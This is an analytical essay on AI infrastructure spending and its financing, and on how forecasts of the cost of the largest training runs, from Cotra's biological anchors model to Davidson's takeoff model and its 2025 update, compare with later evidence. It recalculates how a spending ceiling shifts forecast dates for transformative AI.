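Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that investors already doubted AI spending would earn enough, and that a late-summer rise in interest rates had made it harder for smaller companies to borrow. CoreWeave's shares fell 12%, and the price of insurance against its default reached a record. Amazon's and Alphabet's shares fell only 2% to 2.5%, because their other businesses support their debts.

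The fall in tech stocks was partly about permission to build, which neither cash flow nor GDP share measures. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put around 30% of the American data center capacity expected in 2028 at risk. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that on the day before the fall, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler was thinking about building abroad. Building abroad would lower AI investment in the United States without necessarily lowering the companies' total spending.

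The main company statements about 2027 came the week before shares fell, when Amazon told investors to expect a significant increase in capex. After the fall, Dan Ives, a usually optimistic analyst, still expected more than $1 trillion of capex in 2027, but thought growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. In early December, 金融界 reported that analysts' capex forecasts for the five hyperscalers from 2026 to 2030 totaled $5.8 trillion, $500 billion more than in August. Investors had become less willing to pay for the shares, but analysts did not yet expect less spending.

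### Can AI revenue pay for it?

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic raised their combined annualized revenue from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. The total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies. One argument is that today's capex will soon look modest if revenue keeps growing this fast. The hyperscalers' cash flow may also be growing faster. Amazon's grew by 20% in 2025 and by 33% in the year to June 2026.

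Lenders have also financed AI computing before the revenue arrived. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing for Anthropic, from a program the company announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. The largest piece is $34.5 billion for a special-purpose vehicle that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of it. The other $4.5 billion lacks that protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of the leading labs' computing power.

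That example is good evidence that Anthropic can borrow, but the loans depended heavily on financially stronger companies. Broadcom guarantees most of the chip debt, and Google guarantees part of the data center rent. If AI demand fell, these suppliers would lose sales at the same time as they had to pay on their guarantees.

The hyperscalers are similarly exposed. Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have $2.5 trillion of signed but unfulfilled orders, 40% of it from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both losing money. The companies can show lenders these orders as evidence of future income, but the two labs can pay for theirs only if their revenue keeps rising or investors keep funding them.

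AI revenue is also still low relative to spending. If AI accounts for three-quarters of 2026 capex, spending on AI chips, buildings and power equipment comes to about $580 billion that year. Depreciated over the working lives of the chips and buildings, this costs about $100 billion a year before electricity and staff. Covering that depreciation would take nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at their August rate. Other customers and the hyperscalers' own products also bring in revenue, but revenue has to cover the purchases of 2025 and 2027 as well.

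For now, spending is growing faster than the cash to pay for it. After the October results, analysts added $189 billion to their capex forecasts for fiscal 2026 to 2028 but only $102 billion to their forecasts of operating cash flow. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all to spend more than their cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. That forecast generally assumes faster revenue growth and slower capex growth from 2028.

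Both sides could be right for a while, since lenders can keep financing an unprofitable boom until they lose confidence. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of past investment cycles, places the turning point where the return on the next investment no longer exceeds its financing cost. By this test, the rise in interest rates matters as much as the size of the debt. A data center that earns 7% is worth building with money borrowed at 5.75% but not at 8.5%.

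### What it would take to borrow 3% or 5% of GDP

With capex growing by 70% a year and cash flow by 23%, the number of years until they meet is:

*t = ln(cash flow ÷ capex) ÷ ln(1.70 ÷ 1.23)*

With $600 billion of cash flow and $416 billion of capex in mid-2025, *t* is 1.13 years, so capex overtakes cash flow in August 2026. The $600 billion comes from Epoch AI's curves, so this date necessarily agrees with Epoch AI's. A more independent starting figure for cash flow is $660 billion, which is Morgan Stanley's $1 trillion for 2027 minus the $340 billion rise that analysts expect. Using it moves the crossing only to December 2026.

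If both trends continued, capex would exceed cash flow by about $410 billion in 2027 and $1.1 trillion in 2028. The hyperscalers could probably raise $410 billion, since they raised $255 billion in just over five months of 2026. The 2028 shortfall would be more than 3% of that year's GDP, and covering it would bring capex above 6% of GDP.

Suppose instead that capex stays at a fixed share of GDP from 2027 to 2030, and that GDP grows by 5% a year. The table shows how much the five companies would have to raise from outside over the four years. It leaves out interest, dividends and acquisitions.

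| Capex each year | Cash flow grows 23% a year | Cash flow grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of GDP | $0.1 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 5% of GDP | $2.3 trillion | $3.6 trillion |

If capital spending is 3% of GDP, borrowing is hardly an obstacle. With 23% growth, the companies need outside money only in 2027, and their own cash covers all the spending from 2028. Analysts expect capex of roughly that size and forecast that the five companies' debts will exceed their cash by $311 billion in fiscal 2027, about a third of one year's operating cash flow.

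If spending reaches 5% of GDP, whether cash flow limits it first depends on how fast cash flow grows. Borrowing another $2.3 trillion would raise the companies' debt from $700 billion to $3 trillion in 2030, or 1.8 times that year's cash flow, compared with a little under one in 2026. According to FactSet, rating agencies would typically downgrade the four stronger companies if their debt minus cash reached 1.0 to 1.5 times earnings. They would probably lose their high ratings and pay more to borrow, but companies with higher debt ratios do find lenders. If cash flow grows by only 10% a year, debt reaches four times cash flow, which lenders seem unlikely to allow for an industry whose equipment wears out in five years.

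The hyperscalers' cash flow therefore limits spending first, but this limit rises over time. On the 23% trend, it reaches 3% of GDP in 2028 and 5% in 2031. A forecaster who fixed the limit at its 2026 share of GDP would have to revise it within a year or two.

### Compute growth after 2027

Even if the spending limit rose, the leading labs could not keep increasing their computing power as fast as they have been. Once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's chips, quadrupling their computing power every year would require the industry's capital spending to more than double annually. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

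Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion of AI capex in 2027. Doubling that each year gives $2 trillion in 2028, $4 trillion in 2029 and $8 trillion in 2030, which would be about 20% of US GDP. If its recent trend continues, the hyperscalers' cash flow would be $1.7 trillion in 2030, and no plausible amount of borrowing would make up the difference if the economy grew at its usual pace.

Growth in the labs' revenue supports much the same conclusion. You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a forecast. The growth will slow before then unless AI transforms the economy.

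A slowdown in capex growth wouldn't stop AI progress. If companies spent the same amount on chips every year, their total computing power would still grow for several years, and the newer chips would be better. A lab could also use more of its computing power for one training run. OpenAI's final training runs took less than a tenth of its research computing in 2024, so the largest run could keep growing for some time after the industry's total spending leveled off.

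## Spending forecasts made since 2022 and how they have fared

Since Cotra's 2020 report, several forecasters have estimated the cost of the largest training runs, and most expected lower spending than she did. The largest known run of 2025 cost less than the $1 billion she had forecast, but more than a group of experienced forecasters had predicted in 2022 for 2050.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, mainly because she had lowered her threshold for it. She now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most AI research, since AI could then speed up its own development. Spending had little to do with the change, and she became more cautious about it. Hadshar quotes her as finding a $1 billion training run by 2025 "a little less likely" after a market downturn that hit technology companies especially hard.

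She also raised her estimate of the computation a dollar buys, for three reasons. The successor to her reference chip was two to three times more powerful. Large companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price. Labs were also using about half of a chip's peak speed, up from a third. These corrections raised her figure for 2025 almost tenfold, from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

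The hardware correction matters far more than her doubts about the $1 billion run. On her schedule, spending takes more than six years to grow tenfold. With the new hardware figure, even her conservative $300 million run would buy 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025, nearly three times what $1 billion bought in the original forecast.

She was right to doubt the $1 billion, since Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, cost less than that by either estimate. But her reason for doubt no longer held by 2024, when the hyperscalers' capital expenditure was growing fast again after a dip in 2023.

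Cotra overcorrected her figure for computation per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million to train Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, which is between her old figure and her new one. xAI spent well under half of what she had forecast in 2020 but got about three times as much computation per dollar, after adjusting for inflation. Her two original errors therefore nearly canceled, and Grok 4 used almost the same amount of computation as the 4 × 10^26 FLOP she had forecast.

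Cotra did not change the 1% ceiling, but she wrote that her spending forecast was a simple trendline she hadn't given much thought, and that profitable AI products would probably attract more research investment than the trend implied. She also guessed a 15% chance that training a transformative model would cost less than $10 billion. Since $10 billion is about 3% of the ceiling for 2026, the ceiling would make no difference in that case.

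### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament from June through October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on existential risks. One question was how much someone would spend on computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

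The superforecasters' median forecast for spending on the largest training run of 2024 was $35 million. From their medians for 2024 and 2050, Hadshar inferred that they expected this spending to double every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. At that rate, it wouldn't reach 1% of US GDP until about 2190.

The superforecasters' median forecast for 2030 was about $100 million, according to a comment under Hadshar's follow-up post, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*. They therefore expected spending to double about every four years until 2030, faster than the average rate, and then only about every 13 years.

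The participants discussed their forecasts in teams and wrote down their reasons. Those with low forecasts mostly multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. They argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for a few years, that large companies were cutting costs, and that a shortage of data would keep language models small. Those with high forecasts started from company budgets or past megaprojects and assumed that AI spending would rise quickly to that level. They pointed to competition between rich companies and to a possible national project. Some also argued that AI's effect on the economy could raise the spending ceiling "arbitrarily high".

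The argument about stable costs was out of date by the time the tournament ended. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 for $40 million to $50 million, more than the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024. The public didn't know this yet, but the question counted unreleased models. Hadshar notes that the forecasters don't seem to have discussed them. Cotra had explicitly allowed for unreleased models. Three years later, Grok 4 cost more than the superforecasters' median for 2050.

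Even the highest forecasts were too low. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for the cost of the largest training run was $70 million in 2024. It implied that the cost would double every 6.7 years, reaching about $1 billion in 2050. If costs have followed their recent trend, the largest run of 2026 has already cost more than that.

One argument for low forecasts has held up better. Some participants thought that single experiments could stay small even if total spending on computation rose drastically, because AI systems would become more modular. Labs came to use most of their research computing for work other than final runs, although mainly for experiments and synthetic data.

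The experts' forecasts were roughly ten times closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were. The experts had initially given even higher forecasts but lowered them after discussion.

### What the tournament's forecasts do to Cotra's dates

Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model and left everything else unchanged. The table shows the probability that someone could afford the computation for transformative AI by a given year.

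| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess (2020) | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Spending growth accounts for more of the 40-year delay than any other input. The largest training run in 2090 would cost about $8 billion on the superforecasters' trend, but 1% of GDP, or $1.7 trillion, on Cotra's schedule. Chip prices also contribute, because the superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, compared with every 2.5 years in Cotra's forecast. They were more optimistic than Cotra only about algorithms, and their question on algorithms covered a single image-recognition task.

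The 2090 date comes from running Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs, and it isn't their own prediction. With those inputs, the model gives about a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the superforecasters directly, their median was 3.75%. The question they answered was demanding, since it required world output to exceed its previous record by more than 15% in a single year, but they probably also rejected some of the model's other assumptions.

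### The argument over who was right

In the follow-up post, which she first wrote in early 2023, Hadshar judged Cotra's forecast for the cost of the largest training run of 2025 a bit too aggressive and the superforecasters' much too conservative. Her own guess was $650 million, halfway between Cotra's conservative and main figures. That is about $810 million in 2025 prices, close to the higher estimate of Grok 4's training cost.

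For later years she expected spending to double every three years, somewhat more slowly than Cotra did. She objected to the reasoning behind the ceiling because the Manhattan Project and Apollo seemed to her to give an upper bound on spending, while a forecast needs a middle estimate. She also thought that governments might never back AI as they had backed those projects, and that one company could spend 1% of GDP only if wealth became very concentrated. Even so, her inputs gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2050, slightly higher than Cotra's, because she expected cheaper chips and faster algorithmic progress.

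A commenter on the post was harsher about the superforecasters. The commenter first calculated that even the most aggressive of them expected only a $140 million run in 2032, but this mistakenly applied the average growth rate for 2024 to 2050 to the first few years. The commenter then learned that the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2030 was $250 million, and still thought that was too low.

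Another reader defended the superforecasters by saying that they had made their predictions before ChatGPT came out and before Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI. The commenter replied that Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as computing. That reply is persuasive because half a billion dollars of computing for one lab made a $35 million run in 2024 look like a low guess, even with the information available in 2022. It doesn't prove, however, that the lab would spend it on one run.

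The same commenter's more basic objection was that spending isn't the most important input. If Cotra's other numbers were combined with what the commenter considered a reasonable estimate of the computation needed, the median would be about 2030. Hadshar agreed that the computation requirement matters more, but pointed out that for anyone who accepts Cotra's requirement, the tournament's inputs move the median from 2050 to 2090. Spending forecasts therefore matter most to people who think transformative AI will be very expensive to train, because forecasts for the 2040s are irrelevant if it needs only a few more years of growth.

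The tournament's forecasts also conflicted with Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 model that estimates the computation needed from the measured performance of language models. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* finds that spending growth was again the largest source of disagreement. Epoch AI started from an estimate of GPT-4's cost and extrapolated the historical trend. Its 80% range for yearly growth didn't overlap with the 90% range of either the superforecasters or the experts.

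### Epoch AI's projection of January 2023

Three months after the tournament closed, Epoch AI estimated when the largest run would cost $233 billion, which was 1% of US GDP in 2021. The best guess, 2040, was one of four published dates. They all use the same formula, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

*years to go = orders of magnitude still to grow ÷ orders of magnitude per year*

Google's Minerva, the most expensive training run in the data, cost an estimated $3.27 million in mid-2022. The cost of a run would have to grow by 4.86 orders of magnitude to reach $233 billion. That would take about ten years at 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, the average growth rate for 124 AI systems.

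| Version | Starting cost | Yearly growth | Reaches $233 billion (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend for all systems | $3.27 million, mid-2022 | 3.1-fold | 2032 (2031–2036) |
| Trend for the largest systems | $3.27 million, mid-2022 | 1.6-fold | 2047 (2035–2071) |
| Author's own impression | $200 million, 2025 | 2.0-fold | 2036 (2032–2065) |
| Author's best guess, all things considered | $380 million, 2025 | 1.6-fold | 2040 (2033–2062) |

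The two historical trends differ partly because of AlphaGo, a series of Go-playing programs from DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero cost about $1.5 million in 2017, and no system in the data cost more for about four years. The trend line for the largest systems rises slowly because it begins with these expensive outliers. Cottier and colleagues later estimated growth of 2.4-fold a year, which falls between the two trends.

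The best guess for 2025 was $380 million in 2020 dollars, or about $475 million in 2025 prices, which is very close to Epoch AI's later estimate for Grok 4. The forecast's growth rate of 1.6-fold a year has been less accurate so far, since it is below even the low end of Cottier and colleagues' interval.

Simple extrapolation started from too low a cost. It treated Minerva as the most expensive training run because OpenAI hadn't yet released GPT-4, which cost about twelve times as much. But its growth rate of 3.1-fold a year is close to the almost threefold yearly rise from GPT-4 to Grok 4. At that rate, a twelvefold error in the starting cost shifts the date when a run reaches a given cost by only about two years.

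Epoch AI treated $233 billion as a useful threshold but was very unsure where the true limit lay. It kept the threshold constant after adjusting for inflation, whereas Cotra's ceiling rises with GDP. If the threshold grew by 3% a year, the best guess for when spending would reach it would be a little over a year later.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Also in 2023, Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which spending responds to what AI can do. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes it as a combination of Cotra's approach and economists' models of automation. Chips and algorithms improve at a steady pace in Cotra's model regardless of spending, whereas in Davidson's their progress depends on research spending and is sped up further by AI systems that can already do part of the research.

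Davidson mainly wanted to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He based the estimate on how much more effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) the second kind of AI needs, and how fast effective compute grows. In his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he puts the required increase at a factor of 10,000. He expects effective compute in the largest training runs to grow at least fivefold a year during this period, and possibly 100-fold. At fivefold growth the transition takes nearly six years, and at 100-fold it takes two.

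By Davidson's figures, larger budgets had roughly tripled the computation used in the largest training runs every year for a decade, while cheaper chips had added only about 25% a year. He expected investment to accelerate once investors "wake up" to AI's economic potential. He assumed in his model that this would happen when AI could automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which he equated with about $3 trillion a year of additional world output.

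Davidson's summary also describes physical limits on this growth. In the fastest scenarios, labs scale up their training runs mainly by using a larger fraction of the world's existing chips. This can happen quickly, but only until labs are using most of those chips. Further growth then requires producing more chips, and production is hard to expand because the supply chain is so complex.

The model brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten, which also judges that Davidson and Cotra came pretty close on the growth of willingness to spend, by which it means all the money for chips and data centers. (A 2025 update of the model with newer data gives a much earlier date.)

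AI investment seems to have started growing rapidly sooner than Davidson assumed. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $105 billion a year, a small fraction of $3 trillion, but capital expenditure had been growing by 70% a year since 2023. The comparison isn't conclusive, because his 6% threshold is based on what AI could readily do, and companies may be slow to use it. But the threshold is of little help in predicting when spending will rise if nobody can tell when AI has passed it.

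Davidson considered it a significant weakness that he didn't model companies' profit motive. He thought AI firms might struggle to keep much of the value they create, and so be unable to raise money for training runs costing much more than, say, $5 billion. Money no longer looks like an obstacle at that level, since OpenAI plans to spend ten times as much on computing in 2026.

### Supply limits and returns on investment

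Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) conservatively estimates the 2030 supply of possible bottlenecks, including electric power and chip production, and the largest training run each would allow. It concludes that an advance as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is possible by the end of the decade. Whether it happens depends on companies' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, which the article discusses only briefly.

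The article assumes that a training run lasts between two and nine months. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a run at the 2026 ceiling would need about 57 GW if it lasted nine months and more than 250 GW if it lasted two. A lab that wanted to finish quickly would run out of available power long before its spending reached 1% of GDP.

Microsoft's late deliveries and the rise in chip rental prices in 2026 suggest that supply restricts spending, at least for short periods, but they don't show that supply will still be the limit in 2030.

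Epoch AI has also built GATE, a model of AI's effects on the economy in which investment helps determine how fast chips improve. The rule is:

*yearly growth in chip efficiency = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ*

Here *H* is the current efficiency of chips and *I* is investment in hardware research. The exponent φ reflects how improvements get harder to find as chips get better, and λ reflects how much research projects duplicate each other. The constant θ fits the equation to the growth observed today. The model accounts separately for the physical limit on chip efficiency.

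This rule matters for any spending ceiling. Chip efficiency can keep growing at a constant rate only if investment grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Far from the physical maximum, that happens when:

*growth in chip efficiency = (λ ÷ φ) × growth in investment*

If λ ÷ φ is 5, an invented value, then 6% annual growth in hardware research investment eventually improves chips by about 30% a year, roughly the pace Cotra assumed. Growth of only 3%, in line with GDP, improves them by about 15% a year. A limit on the whole industry's investment could therefore slow hardware progress as well as the growth of the largest training run. Cotra's model leaves this out, since its chip prices fall at the same rate before and after spending reaches the ceiling.

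Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use what companies have already spent to infer how much profit they expect from AI. They argue that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to their investment. On this view, spending can rise as far as expected profits justify, and it falls when those expectations do. Spending is a reliable guide to future profits only if executives judge them correctly, and during the telecoms boom companies invested heavily in expectation of profits that never came.

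### How the forecasts compare

The table compares the forecasts of spending on training runs, in roughly 2020 prices. The dates for the superforecasters and Hadshar come from extending their growth rates until spending reaches the ceiling, which is assumed to rise by 3% a year.

| Forecast | Largest run of 2025 | Yearly growth afterwards | Reaches the 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | $1 billion | 1.4-fold | 2042 |
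| Superforecasters (2022) | $35 million (end of 2024) | 1.09-fold | about 2190 |
| Epoch AI (2023), trend for all systems | about $100 million | 3.1-fold | 2032 |
| Epoch AI (2023), best guess | $380 million | 1.6-fold | 2040 |
| Hadshar (2023) | $650 million | 1.3-fold | 2054 |
| Grok 4, with growth at recent rates | $390–640 million | 2.4- to 3.5-fold | 2030–2032 |

The forecasts by Cotra and Hadshar and Epoch AI's best guess were all within a factor of three of Grok 4's cost. Their growth rates differ more from the recent trend, because all three forecasters expected spending growth to slow after the early 2020s. That expectation has hardly been tested, since the measured growth rates cover only the years up to 2025 and no lab has published the cost of a larger run since. The best evidence for 2026 is that OpenAI planned to triple its total spending on computation, which doesn't suggest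 a slowdown.

The forecasts also differ in what eventually stops the growth. Only Cotra's sets a ceiling at a fixed share of GDP, while Epoch AI's 2023 projection borrowed her threshold as a milestone. Her ceiling is simple and gives a definite date for when spending reaches it, but it doesn't depend on how profitable AI turns out to be, though it rises if AI speeds up the economy. If GDP grew by 15% a year, a ceiling of 1% of GDP would double every five years, still much slower than the two-year doubling she assumed for spending below the ceiling.

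Davidson's model and the profit-based reasoning of Wachter and Wachter allow spending to grow with what AI can do or earn. This is closer to how companies make decisions, and it can explain a boom that GDP growth can't. But it makes the forecast circular, because more spending produces better AI, which attracts more spending. A small error in estimating the strength of that effect can change the predicted date by many years.

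Limits on power and chips are easier to estimate for the next few years, because power plants and chip factories take years to build and their owners announce them in advance. Over a longer period, the supply of both depends on spending. A company willing to pay enough in 2026 can't have 150 GW of data centers in 2028, but it might have them in 2036.

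## Rerunning the model: how much the ceiling moves the arrival date

Even a ceiling ten times as high would bring Cotra's median date for transformative AI forward by less than three years. Algorithmic progress at the rate researchers have since measured could bring it forward by more than a decade. Both results follow from how fast the model's three factors (spending, chip prices and algorithms) change.

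### How much growth the ceiling removes

The three factors multiply, so their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude per year. Spending doubles every two years until it reaches the ceiling, and chip prices halve every 2.5 years. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's range has algorithmic efficiency doubling every two to three years, and the table uses 2.5 years.

| Orders of magnitude per year | Below the ceiling | At the ceiling |
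|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.151 | 0.013 |
| Chip prices | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Algorithms | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Total | 0.391 | 0.254 |

Once spending reaches the ceiling, growth in effective computation slows by about a third, from 2.5-fold a year to 1.8-fold. Chips and algorithms keep improving at the same pace as before.

Suppose a transformative model would take 2 × 10^35 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. The forecast starts from 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, which leaves 8.7 orders of magnitude to grow:

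*2025 to 2042: 17.3 years × 0.391 = 6.8 orders of magnitude*

*after 2042: 1.9 remaining ÷ 0.254 = 7.6 years*

The run becomes affordable in 2050, Cotra's median date. Her model spreads probability over many possible compute requirements, so this run is only a stand-in for the median, but it shows how far each assumption moves the date.

### A higher or lower ceiling

Spending doesn't reach the ceiling before 2042, when the largest affordable training run is about 2.4 × 10^33 FLOP. Raising the ceiling therefore changes the arrival date only if a transformative model needs more compute than that.

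If the ceiling were 10% of GDP, spending would keep doubling every two years until late 2049. The 2 × 10^35 FLOP run would then become affordable after 8.7 ÷ 0.391 = 22.2 years, in 2047 instead of 2050. Removing the ceiling would give the same date, because spending wouldn't reach 10% of GDP by 2047.

Raising the ceiling tenfold adds at most one order of magnitude, which at the slower rate brings the arrival date forward by 1 ÷ 0.254 = 3.9 years. Only runs that become affordable after 2049 get the full benefit, because spending takes more than seven years to grow from the old ceiling to the new one. Across Cotra's range for algorithms, the full benefit is 3.5 to 4.3 years.

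A lower ceiling has a similarly small effect. A ceiling of 0.2% to 0.5% of GDP, based on the costs of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, would delay the 2050 date by one to three years.

These results assume that chips and algorithms keep improving at a constant rate, but Cotra's spreadsheet limits both. Chips can't exceed 10^24 FLOP per dollar, and total algorithmic gains after 2025 can't exceed two orders of magnitude for the anchors that need the least compute or five for those that need the most. Once algorithms stop improving, each tenfold increase in spending brings the arrival date forward by 7.5 years instead of 3.9. If chips also stopped improving, which doesn't happen until about 2078, only GDP growth would increase the available compute, and a tenfold increase in the ceiling would bring the date forward by 78 years.

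Because spending in the spreadsheet slows gradually as it nears the ceiling, raising the ceiling also affects dates before 2042. If spending follows an ordinary logistic curve, a 10% ceiling makes a run that would have become affordable in 2039 affordable about three months earlier, and one from 2042 about eight months earlier.

### Reaching one percent in 2030

The recent growth of training costs suggests that spending could reach the ceiling of 1% of GDP around 2030, twelve years ahead of Cotra's schedule. Her schedule allows $5.7 billion for a training run in 2030, while the ceiling that year is $282 billion, both in 2020 dollars. That is 50 times as much, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. In the original forecast, affordable computation grows by 0.391 orders of magnitude a year, so it takes 1.7 ÷ 0.391 = 4.3 years to grow that much. A run that the original forecast makes affordable in 2034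 would therefore be affordable in 2030.

This would roughly double the model's probability for 2030. Epoch AI's summary gives about 8% before 2030, 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. A straight line between the last two figures gives about 16% for 2034, which would become the probability for 2030.

The lead then shrinks, because spending that has reached the ceiling can grow only as fast as GDP, while spending on the original schedule grows faster until the two are equal in 2042. The date of any training run that would have become affordable after 2042 therefore doesn't change, and Cotra's median stays at 2050.

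The next table applies both changes to five of Cotra's six anchors, using Epoch AI's median requirement for each and the spreadsheet's limits. The three horizon anchors differ in how long each try at a task lasts, from seconds or minutes for the short horizon to years for the long one. In the genome anchor, the model has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. The table omits the lifetime anchor, the computation a brain performs by age 32, because the spending in Cotra's original schedule would already pay for it in about 2029.

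| Anchor | FLOP needed | Original | Ceiling of 10% | 1% reached in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 2039 | 2039 | 2037 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 2041 | 2041 | 2041 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2047 | 2045 | 2047 |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 2057 | 2053 | 2057 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2078 | 2070 | 2078 |

An early spending boom therefore brings the arrival date forward only for the anchors that require less compute, while a higher ceiling matters only for those that require more. If both happened, spending could pass 1% of GDP in the early 2030s and reach 10% a few years later, which would move the arrival date from 2050 to 2046.

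The ceiling would matter far more if it kept the largest training run at its present size. That could happen if the industry's total investment, already above 2% of GDP, had reached its limit and labs didn't shift more of their computing power to training. If spending on the largest run grew only with GDP from Cotra's $1.4 billion in 2026, her median date would move from 2050 to 2059, the longest delay that the dispute over company investment could plausibly cause.

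### The 2025 update of Davidson's model

In 2025 John Crox put newer data into Davidson's takeoff model. Astral Codex Ten's verdict on Cotra relies on this update. Crox started from a version that predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040 and made two changes.

The larger change in the growth rates came from using Epoch AI's measurements. The computation used in the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms were becoming three times as efficient each year, so effective computation was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original model. Using the measured growth moved the arrival date from 2040 to late 2034.

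Crox also lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, measured with 2022 algorithms. To get the new figure, he guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and estimated their effective computation at about 10^27 FLOP. He then applied Davidson's assumptions about how much more computation each further step in automation takes. Lowering the requirement alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox's headline date of 2030 is an average that also reflects an aggressive scenario ending in 2026 and a conservative one ending in 2035.

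The 2030 date depends on the lower requirement as well as Epoch AI's numbers, which give 2034 without it. Alexander leaves out the requirement when he describes the date as the result of recalculating Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers. The 2.5% is much less well supported than the growth rates. Crox acknowledged that it was hard to support with data and considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

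Crox allowed for a limit on spending. He thought computation could keep growing at its recent pace only until about 2030, because the next generation of data centers would then cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars. In his model, the growth of training computation therefore slows from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold a year by 2030. The limit hardly affects his dates. In the central scenario, AI can do half of all AI research by the end of 2027 with data centers that cost about $10 billion. In the conservative scenario, the data centers of 2035 cost about $15 billion, far below 1% of GDP.

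### Was the spending forecast nearly right?

In February 2026, Alexander compared Cotra's yearly growth rates with Epoch AI's. Willingness to spend grows by a factor of 1.4 a year in her model and 1.7 in Epoch's data, which he called pretty close. Algorithms improve by 30% a year in her model and by 200% in Epoch's data, and he attributed her late date mostly to that difference.

The 1.7 probably measures yearly growth in the number of chips used in a training run, not in the run's cost. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in training computation to the quantity of hardware. In Alexander's figures, training computation grows 3.6-fold a year, and a 1.7-fold rise accounts for about the same share of that on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from faster chips and from training runs that last about 1.5 times as long each year.

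Cotra's spending figure already includes the length of the training run, so the comparable growth rate is 1.7 × 1.5, or about 2.6-fold a year. That is close to the 2.4-fold that Cottier and colleagues found. On her measure, the gap is therefore between 1.4-fold and roughly 2.4-fold growth a year.

Spending that grows 1.7-fold a year is 2.5 times as high after five years as spending that grows 1.4-fold, and six times as high after ten. Compared with the same 1.4-fold growth, spending that grows 2.4-fold a year is 14 times as high after five years and about 200 times as high after ten. Starting from a $1 billion run in 2025, spending would reach the ceiling in 2036 at 1.7-fold growth, instead of 2042 at 1.4-fold.

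However, the comparison also mixes two periods. Cotra's 1.4-fold growth begins in 2025, whereas the measurements come mostly from earlier years, for which she expected much faster growth. Her figures of $20 million for 2020 and $1 billion for 2025 imply growth of 2.2- to 2.4-fold a year, which is very close to the measured rate.

So Alexander's favorable verdict holds up for growth before 2025, though his figures don't show why. Cotra was also fairly close on the level of spending in 2025, but the slower growth she forecast after that is largely untested, and her ceiling hasn't been tested at all.

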